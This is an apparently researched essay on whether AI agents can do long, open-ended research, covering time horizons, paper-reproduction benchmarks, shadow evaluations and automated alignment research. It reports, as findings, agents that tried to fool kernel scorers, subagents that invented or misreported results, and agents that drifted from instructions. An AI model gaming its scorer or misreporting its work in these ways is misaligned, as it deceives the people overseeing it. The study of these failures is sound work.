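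Cotra doubts that dividing up the work will succeed completely. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who don't know the whole plan might take two months. It also requires a kind of planning that people do badly when they don't understand the project, and an agent's skill at 80-hour coding tasks may not carry over to it. Research may be harder to divide than software, because researchers often can't list the pieces until they have early results.

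### Reproducing papers

Reproducing papers is a useful test of the view that task length decides whether agents match human experts. The work can take days, but the agent doesn't need to come up with a new method or research question because the paper provides the idea and the target results.

The amount of work depends on what the agent starts with. In CORE-Bench, a 2024 test by Siegel and colleagues, it has the original code and data. At the hardest level, it must work out from the README file how to install and run everything, then answer questions about the results. The papers come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. The best agent in 2024 solved 21% of the hardest tasks. Less than two years later, agents were scoring close to the maximum, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines what their scores mean.

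The study reports that some tasks were flawed, which became apparent only once accuracy was high. If a tenth of a benchmark's tasks have wrong answers or missing files, the flaws are easy to miss while agents fail four tasks in five, but when an agent fails only one in ten, the flawed tasks are the ones it still fails. It therefore introduces a corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, and a separate set of 19 tasks that extends the test to physics, engineering and economics. The old low scores partly reflected flawed tasks, so agents may have been more capable in 2024 than they seemed, though such tasks can't account for most of the 79% they failed.

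PaperBench gives agents no code and asks them to rebuild machine learning papers from scratch, as *NatureBench* (2026) describes it. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released it in 2025 with 20 papers. A language model grades each attempt against a rubric that the paper's own authors helped write. The rubrics contain 8,316 requirements in total, about 400 per paper, covering whether the agent wrote the right code, ran it and got matching results.

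Starace and colleagues also asked machine learning PhDs to attempt some of the papers, and compared them with OpenAI's o1 over 48 hours. The agent led at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but its score hardly moved after that. The PhDs started slowly, probably because they were reading the paper, and overtook it after about a day. On three papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 reached 26.6%. RE-Bench had shown the same reversal on eight-hour tasks. A lack of ideas can't explain the reversal in PaperBench, since both sides had the paper, so it is some of the best early evidence for the length view.

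Those results describe models from 2024. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests ten more recent agent setups on 93 tasks in 12 research areas, many outside machine learning. The best setup earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 tasks (14%). On 71 tasks, no setup achieved a full reproduction.

The length view predicts a wide gap between partial and full credit, because one mistake anywhere spoils a full reproduction. But if a task had ten independent parts and the agent had a 59% chance of getting each one right, it would get all ten right about once in 200 tries. The actual rate is one in seven, which means the agent does well throughout some papers and badly throughout others. As with GPT-5's two-hour tasks, something besides length makes certain papers hard.

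Wu and colleagues' findings point to validation as a possible obstacle. Agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but were weakest at showing that their results supported the paper's claim. More interaction with the task didn't necessarily help, as it usually should have if length were the main obstacle. An agent that can't tell whether it has succeeded has no reason to keep working and no good way to choose what to fix next.

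### What a larger budget buys

A time horizon also depends on how many tokens the tester lets the agent use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) includes the token limit when it reports a result. It estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cybersecurity tasks that take experts 16 minutes. AISI adds that results under this limit understate what the best models can do.

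In a later study, AISI raised the token budget step by step and measured how performance changed. An agent can use extra tokens for one longer attempt, with more time to find and fix problems, or for several separate attempts, as in RE-Bench's best-of-*k*.

Every model's horizon grew with the token budget, and newer models gained more. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens per task, compared with every 67 to 91 days on a smaller budget. Over a year, the slower rates would multiply the horizon by 16 to 44, and the faster ones by 160 to 560. These estimates rest on too few models to be forecasts, but they do show that the token budget accounts for some of the apparent limit on task length, and that a test with a small, fixed budget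 will understate the progress of newer models most.

Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks. Some of this is probably noise, but a single number for length can't show that a model has improved at some tasks and gotten worse at others of similar length.

Supporters of the length view can answer the worry about cost by comparing what agents cost with what people are paid. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as tasks have got longer. The estimate covers only successful runs. An agent with a 50% success rate needs two tries on average, so the cost is about 6% if failures cost as much as successes. Somebody also has to check the results, and for a week-long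 project that may cost more than the agent.

Agents compare less well with people when people have already made the easy improvements. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a highly optimised record from March 2026 and allowing up to $10,000 a run. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% of speed, though it called this very uncertain. Most of the human hours went into ideas that didn't work. METR also calculated how much a company could spend on an agent before human labour became better value, and the results ranged from nothing to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. At the human rate, even $3,300 pays for little more than a 1% speedup.

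METR likewise found in its November update that agents do somewhat worse on tasks that cost more to run. This fits the part of the view about cost, but it fits the fast-scoring view equally well, because long training runs are both expensive and slow to score.

### Whether horizons carry over to messier work

Critics reply that a horizon measured on well-specified tasks is little guide to how agents do on other tasks. METR agrees with much of this. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs, and it says that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or a mistake has serious consequences. They found that among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones.

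Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in their own research work. Naam estimates that in September the best models would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks, compared with about 12 minutes on real work at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The METR horizon is therefore 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's. Comparing the same models reduces these ratios to 33 and 41.

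These ratios are rough. METR didn't measure the longer horizons, which Naam converted from an index of benchmark scores. Some real tasks may also be impossible for anyone, which greatly shortens an 80% horizon. If 15% of requests can't succeed, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

The defenders' better answer is that a task's length depends on who is timed doing it. When METR had people fix problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Most of METR's task lengths come from timing people new to the work. If the companies' figures are based on staff who know the code, this difference alone would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to between about two- and sevenfold.

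Any remaining gap between messier and tidier tasks could be only a delay. Kwa and colleagues found that agents were improving at about the same rate on both, and METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, from different starting points. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, even a constant 33-fold gap would mean that agents' performance on messy work lags by about 18 months.

The argument therefore depends on whether the gap is constant. Naam says it is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. His evidence covers only five months at one company, but the evidence on the other side is limited too. Kwa and colleagues scored even their messier tasks automatically, and they don't rule out slower progress on the work needed to automate engineering jobs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*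 gives a similar caution about the recent speed-up in AI progress, which it finds mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models against automatic checks.

Evidence from inside Anthropic has the same limitation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

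Cotra expected agents to pass 100 hours on METR's kind of software task by the end of 2026, but thought full automation of AI research that year unlikely because agents seemed worse than people at research judgment and creativity. The view that length decides can account for this gap if those abilities improve as time horizons grow. METR's November tests don't yet support that view, since agents with time horizons of about a working week still fell short of people on judgment tasks.

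## The view that judgment is a separate ability: open-ended research questions

Some researchers regard judgment as separate from the ability to complete long tasks, so they expect an agent that can finish a week's programming to fail at a week's research. On this view, an agent can do all the engineering in a research project and still make no progress if nobody has told it what a good result would look like. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent can speed up a kernel by hill-climbing, the steady improvement of a known score, but can't use hill-climbing to decide which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle a question, or when to abandon an approach and start over.

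The view is hard to test, because only an informed person can assess the result of a judgment task, and informed people often disagree.

### Shadow evaluations

AI systems have written papers that passed peer review. Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another company, Intology, reports that a leading conference on language processing accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

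Kirgis and colleagues think such acceptances are weak evidence. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also easily generate many papers, submit them all and report only the successes. If a weak paper has a one-in-five chance of acceptance, a developer who submits five has a 67% chance of at least one success.

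Their alternative is the shadow evaluation, in which an agent receives the central research question of a strong paper that isn't public yet. The paper's authors then grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have seen the findings in training and can't look them up, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published results for two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One is about whether researchers can describe and control a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits. Fine-tuning a model to be more cheerful, for example, changes its weights, and researchers can treat that change as a direction in the space. The agent had to find a way to shift chosen traits by changing the model's weights, test whether the shifts were independent, and check whether they affected some behaviour it hadn't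 trained for.

The other paper concerns models such as TabPFN, which use labelled rows of a table as examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Their accuracy can drop unnoticed if the new rows come from a different population. The agent had to design a method that detected such drops without the correct labels and ignored harmless changes in the data. It also had to explain why the method suited this kind of model in particular.

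Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 of model credits, GPUs and full internet access. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute graded the personality paper, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto graded the TabPFN paper, and both rejected the agent's work.

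| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

### What the agents did well

The engineering went better than expected. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 coauthors had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. Instead, the agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except a bug in OpenClaw itself. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and repaired it.

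The literature reviews impressed both graders, who also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. This is evidence against the simplest form of the judgment view, that agents can't think of anything worth testing.

Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a better story. The agents gave up their most attractive claims when the experiments didn't support them, unlike agents writing GPU kernels, which often tried to fool their scorer. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

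A few minor findings interested the graders. The personality agent found that training a model on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, which Africa considered surprising given earlier work. The TabPFN agent's alarm beat two existing methods on artificially altered data. But it scored 0.76 on that data and only 0.60 on real data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nguyen also thought the alarm largely repeated earlier researchers' methods.

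### How the projects failed

Both projects began to go wrong early. Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes: poor judgment about what is good enough to publish, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, failure to backtrack, poor awareness of resources, and drift from instructions.

The personality agent set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods. It tested the first one quickly, saw some positive results and dropped the other two, so its exploration ended after five hours. Kirgis and colleagues had seen similar haste in pilot runs, so their rules barred the agents from starting to write in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient.

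The agent had hoped to show that trained traits carried over to other behaviours, but an early test found no such effect, so it built the paper around weaker claims. A later comparison, which gave a rival method the same training budget, overturned the new main claim too. In the extra day, the agent risked nine hours on a test of another method, which also failed.

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind requested could exist. Nguyen called this "a huge leap", since the failure of a few methods doesn't rule out the rest.

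The experiments were also too small to justify rejecting the ideas. If a small test misses a real effect 60% of the time, an agent that tests each idea once and drops it after a failure will discard most of its good ideas. The agents made this worse by testing their most ambitious idea first, so each hasty rejection left them with something less interesting. They could have started a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts to look for a new approach, but they rarely did this, even though they used subagents all the time for other work.

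Both agents could check their spending and the time, yet both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human text how long work takes people, and underestimate how much more an agent can do in a few hours.

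The agents followed instructions less and less as the projects went on. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Only one agent used the paid review it had been told to get.

The last two failure modes, involving resources and instructions, are roughly what the length view predicts, because both involve keeping track of a long project. The early decisions are harder to explain this way. The personality agent chose its method after five hours, well within the time agents can work productively on programming tasks.

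### Reviews that agents don't act on

Each agent could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the draft and a NeurIPS review form, and could also use three outside AI reviewing tools. Across 15 rounds of revision, the subagents never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the flaws that the human graders later did. One subagent called the personality traits "hand-picked", as Africa did. Another objected that failed tests of "six hand-designed statistics" could not establish the TabPFN paper's general conclusion, which was also Nguyen's main complaint.

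The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa observed that the personality agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The agents gave serious criticisms about the same weight as the many small ones that came with them. When the outside tools disagreed, both agents relied too heavily on the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

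This is some of the best evidence that judgment can fail even when information is available. The agents had been told repeatedly that their data were badly chosen, but they didn't recognize that this criticism mattered more than the others and required a new experiment rather than more careful wording.

It is weaker evidence that AI reviewers can recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The subagents were also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers the experts rejected outright.

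### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold, to check that the failures weren't specific to one model or scaffold. They kept the budgets the same. If the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed its paper, and the scaffold gave the agent the review and had it continue working.

The new agent, by contrast, spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses and had little left when it began to test one at a larger scale. It had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper, which had badly formatted figures and no appendices.

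It did better than the Opus agent in one respect, because it found and used a dataset with a real change in population, while the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But its experiments were still too small, and Kirgis and colleagues judged that it made no new contribution. It too reported a negative result honestly.

The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw caused the main failures. It also shows that "poor resource awareness" covers quite different behaviour. One agent gave up with money left and the other ran out, so fixing the first problem could easily make the second worse.

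### Objections to the shadow evaluations

The sample is very small, with two papers and five runs, including the repeat and two pilots. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the failures were consistent across the runs, but accept that the results may not apply to more incremental research. They plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

Another objection is that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way, which could have affected the grades. In a side comment on the review form, Africa complained that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper", a fault an ordinary reviewer would not notice. Both graders also coauthored the study, and some of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence.

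Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and reply that the papers were unambiguously poor. The details support this, since a grader's preferences can't explain a paper that exceeds the page limit or one with no charts of its results in the main text. The AI reviewers also independently raised many of the same criticisms. Bias might have lowered a paper's score by a point, but it probably didn't turn an acceptance into a rejection.

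Blind grading has since given a similar result. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 in four fields and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which work came from an AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success.

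The experts gave their lowest ratings to the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This is evidence against the possibility that a model scores badly on such a comparison because it has good ideas that people overlooked. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the models, because it sets untested proposals against published papers, which have already passed a selection process.

Better scaffolds might also help, as most of the coauthors surveyed beforehand thought possible. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold using logs from the pilot runs, but it made sweeping changes based on a single run and fixed none of the basic problems. The bug in OpenClaw may have done some harm, since the agent lost its working context each time it occurred. The TabPFN run, with 14 of these resets, got a lower grade than the personality run, with five, but both failed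 in the same ways, and the repeat in Codex did not have the bug.

The design may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to write up a negative result, because the agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. But a person in the same position could still have used the remaining four days to look for a better approach.

More reasoning improved the papers. In the pilots, Opus 4.8 had its reasoning turned off, and its papers were too poor to send to the graders. Kirgis and colleagues think that still more reasoning at each step might improve the results, but that more days or money would not. If they are right, newer models may show better judgment even if giving them more time on a project doesn't help.

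### Choosing between research proposals

A six-day project requires memory, planning and writing as well as judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) isolates one part of judgment by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Each choice requires no code and takes minutes, so task length can't explain a failure.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that no existing test covers. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each question's proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

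The benchmark includes a preference only if one researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart and reported strong confidence in both scores after discussion. Baig and colleagues also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. To estimate how well people do, they compared these preferences with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and the two agreed 77% of the time.

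The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. The lowest of the other 18 models agreed on about 41%, and none of the 18 was clearly better than guessing. Those 18 included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest models at agent tasks. As the judgment view predicts, models that were very good at engineering had little or no skill at choosing between proposals.

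Even Fable 5's lead might be luck, though the model probably has some real ability. Guessing on 92 pairs gives a score with a standard error of about five percentage points. If all 19 models guessed independently, the best of them would reach about 60% between a third and a half of the time. However, Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% as they let it reason longer, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

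Fable 5 did much worse on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, so its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about four of the 18 right, much worse than guessing. Researchers and models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Part of the gap between models and people therefore comes from ignoring an instruction, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did, rather than from poor taste in research.

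The human figure of 77% applies to the clearest cases, after researchers had discussed the proposals. Before discussion, and with no filter for confidence, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The models had no discussion partner. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, so the benchmark measures whether models share experts' first impressions. That is useful to know, but first impressions are only a small part of research judgment, and the benchmark doesn't test which proposals would have worked.

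### METR's two judgment tasks

The November capability update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported the latest time horizons and also covered two judgment tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR develops such evaluations itself, so the graders knew what they needed. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful.

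In the other task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The task is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset that METR (2026) had already used to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes LMCA as containing 287 positions and 763 critiques of them, all written by people. The model reads a position and a critique, then rates the critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including correctness, strength and how central the point it attacks is to the position.

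A program compares the model's ratings with those of a human rater. If the human found the critique reasonably clear, the penalty is

$$0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{overall}}| + 0.2\,|\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{single issue}}|$$

where each Δ is the difference between the two ratings. Suppose that a well-written critique fools the model. The human rates it 0.3 overall, 0.4 for strength and 0.5 for correctness, while the model gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If both rate its centrality at 0.8 and agree on everything else, the penalty is 0.15 + 0.048 + 0.03, or about 0.23.

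LMCA's scorer is therefore as fast as any kernel benchmark's, but this doesn't help the model, which gets no score while it works and has to judge the argument itself. The task also shows that judgment tasks and verifiable ones are not sharply separate, since a program can grade an answer once a person has supplied the ratings. But the grade is only as good as that person's judgment, and philosophers disagree about arguments at least as much as researchers do about proposals.

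### Whether newer models are closing the gap

The shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's best model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

METR (2026) did test a model from the same generation, Claude Mythos 5. In June, METR ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. But on a separate open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise, the sort of mistake that spoiled the shadow papers.

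Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR staff found none of the designs useful, so a model can apparently approach the bar without producing anything METR would want to use. Even so, a rise of this size in a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that engineering improves while judgment does not.

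*TASTE* shows no such clear progress. Of the models from late 2025 and mid-2026 that Baig and colleagues tested, only Fable 5, from mid-2026, clearly beat guessing. Opus 5, also from mid-2026, did not. With only 92 pairs, the test could miss a small improvement, but it would have shown a jump to the human level of 77%.

METR (2026) considers Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model it has described, a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget. METR thinks it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but is uncertain. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

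## The view that vague work can be turned into scored work

An agent with poor research judgment can still make progress if it has a number to raise. On this view, people can find such a number for much of the work that agents now do badly. They build a proxy score, an easily measured stand-in for the quality they want, and agents search for whatever raises it. Agents would then match or beat human experts on more of this work whenever someone wrote a good enough scorer.

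Building a scorer can mean either deciding how to measure a vague goal, such as making a model honest, or finding a quicker substitute for a good measure that takes too long to obtain, such as a model's accuracy after a week of training. Agents have had good results with both, but finding a quicker substitute doesn't make a vague goal clearer.

### Weak-to-strong training

One vague problem in AI safety is how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. It is hard to study directly because people who can't judge a system's answers also can't tell whether their supervision worked. Weak-to-strong training is a smaller version of the problem that researchers can score. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The researchers have the true labels, so they can measure how well the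 stronger model does despite the mistakes in its training.

Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with true labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it trained on the true labels. A student that reaches 65% using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.25.

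*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave this problem to agents. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days on what Anthropic describes as four of the most promising methods from earlier research, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

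Each agent chose its own experiments, shared its findings and code with the others, and could submit predictions to a remote scorer any number of times. A training run took less than two hours. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions, and they progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score.

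One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, began by prompting the untrained student to compare each pair of replies, using several wordings and both orders. The agent then estimated how often the teacher was wrong on different kinds of example, and combined the teacher's labels with the student's comparisons to estimate the probability that each label was correct. It trained the student on these probabilities, then used the student's new predictions to help correct them for a second round.

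The agents had far more time than the researchers, who would have worked about 112 hours in total at eight hours a day. The agents were also free to invent methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. The result is good evidence that agents can go well beyond known methods on a problem like this, but it doesn't show how well two people would have done with the same freedom and 800 hours.

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the methods on two new tasks, which were to judge whether answers to maths problems were correct and whether pieces of code were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. The best method worked on both tasks. The other, which relied on the student's untrained guesses, worked on maths but failed on code, where those guesses were much worse.

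Wen and colleagues also applied the 0.78 method to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that asking only for a one-letter choice between replies drew out the model's opinions badly. They don't report a similar trial of the 0.97 method, so there is no evidence yet that the best result holds on a large model.

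### Ten measured alignment failures

Making a model behave well is an even vaguer goal, but researchers have written public benchmarks for many kinds of bad behaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports how well agents mitigated ten of these behaviours. One is sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else. Another is deception, where a model states something it knows to be false. The other eight include obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick, following instructions hidden in a document, and making claims that a source doesn't support.

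For each failure, agents looked for a way to train a small open model, with about two to seven billion parameters, so that it misbehaved less. Chen and colleagues scored every method on three to five benchmarks. On each one, they calculated the share *c* of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean:

$$\text{score} = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

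A method that closes half the distance on two benchmarks and a tenth on the third scores 0.29, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.37. If it makes no progress on the third, it scores zero. An agent therefore can't win by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

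Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Another copy of the model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or imitating a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes of training time on one GPU.

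For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. They also appeared in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool that stages multi-turn conversations to provoke bad behaviour. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to satisfy the original benchmarks.

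For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of these failures, no human idea both scored above zero and avoided damaging the model's other abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

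However, the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. They contributed about four ideas per failure, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods. If the agents worked at a steady pace, they had scored about 20 methods by the time they passed the best human idea. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison. It is better evidence of the value of testing many ideas than of who has better ones.

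Their other experiment with human ideas is more informative. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that a researcher's choice of direction adds little when the literature is good and a scorer is available. The result doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas, because the agents in both groups had read the same survey of human research.

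Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used only about 2,400 examples and produced a model that scored 65% in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is more encouraging than the weak-to-strong trial on Sonnet 4. But the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, and the audits covered only the same ten failures.

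### Cheaper substitutes for slow tests

Agents in both studies could test an idea within two hours. When a test takes longer, they need a faster proxy that predicts its result. DuoDiscover, a system from October 2026, searches for such a proxy together with the solution it will score. *Janus* (2026) describes a similar method for scientific problems that require long simulations. A language model reads the problem description and the results of a few real simulations, then writes a short program that predicts the outcome for new candidates. The search uses this program to choose candidates, and the language model revises the program as more real results come in.

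In one test, a language model used only 12 simulations of a computer network to write a formula predicting how much data the network would lose under other conditions. The formula followed the measured losses more closely than five standard statistical methods fitted to the same 12 results. The language model presumably had the advantage of some prior information about how networks behave, which the statistical methods lacked.

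The proxy needs revising because the search keeps reaching new kinds of candidates. A formula that fits ordinary candidates may be badly wrong for the unusual ones that turn up later, and if it scores those too highly, the search will favor them.

Finding a proxy can take a lot of computation. *Bi-EZP* (2026) describes a search for formulas that predict a neural network's accuracy before it is trained. The search needs the real accuracies of many trained networks, but the resulting formula can score another network without training it. The method therefore saves computation only if people use the formula often enough to make up for the search.

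An agent can also choose a proxy that looks sensible but turns out to be useless. *SailSearch* (2026) describes agents working on Market Split, a family of puzzles in which yes-or-no choices must satisfy several equations exactly. A test could run for hours and find nothing, so an agent needed a way to decide which rewriting of the equations to test further. It first favoured the one that had produced the nearest miss. Following this rule, it ran more than five million checks on one rewriting without finding a solution, then divided its effort more evenly.

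### Predicting results before running them

A language model can also predict, without writing a formula, which of two programs will do better. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18,438 pairs drawn from 895 solutions that agents had written for 26 Kaggle contests. For each pair, a model read both programs and a report on the data, then chose the likely winner. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time.

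Predictions made without running the programs were 61.5% accurate. Zheng and colleagues found that running the programs and comparing their scores on held-back training data identified the winner on the final test only 72.2% of the time. A prediction that takes seconds therefore provides about half the improvement over guessing that hours of computing would provide.

The model's accuracy was 56.7% when it saw only the task and the code, and 61.3% when it also saw a written report on the data, which described features such as a rare category.

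Zheng and colleagues built these predictions into an agent called FOREAGENT. It proposes ten changes at a time, compares them by prediction and runs only the most promising. They tested it on five scientific Kaggle contests against AIDE, which evaluates its candidates by running them. FOREAGENT reached its best results in about a sixth of the time, considered 3.2 times as many candidates, and raised the share of human entrants it beat by 6%.

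The method works better as a filter than as a replacement for testing. The model picked the best of five solutions only 31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Every contest came with a metric, so FOREAGENT supports the claim that agents can get around slow scoring, but not the claim that they can score vague work.

### Improving a research agent against held-out tests

AIDE² applies the idea to the vague goal of building a better research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Weco AI had one agent repeatedly rewrite another's scaffold, the code around its underlying models. The models stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the scaffold.

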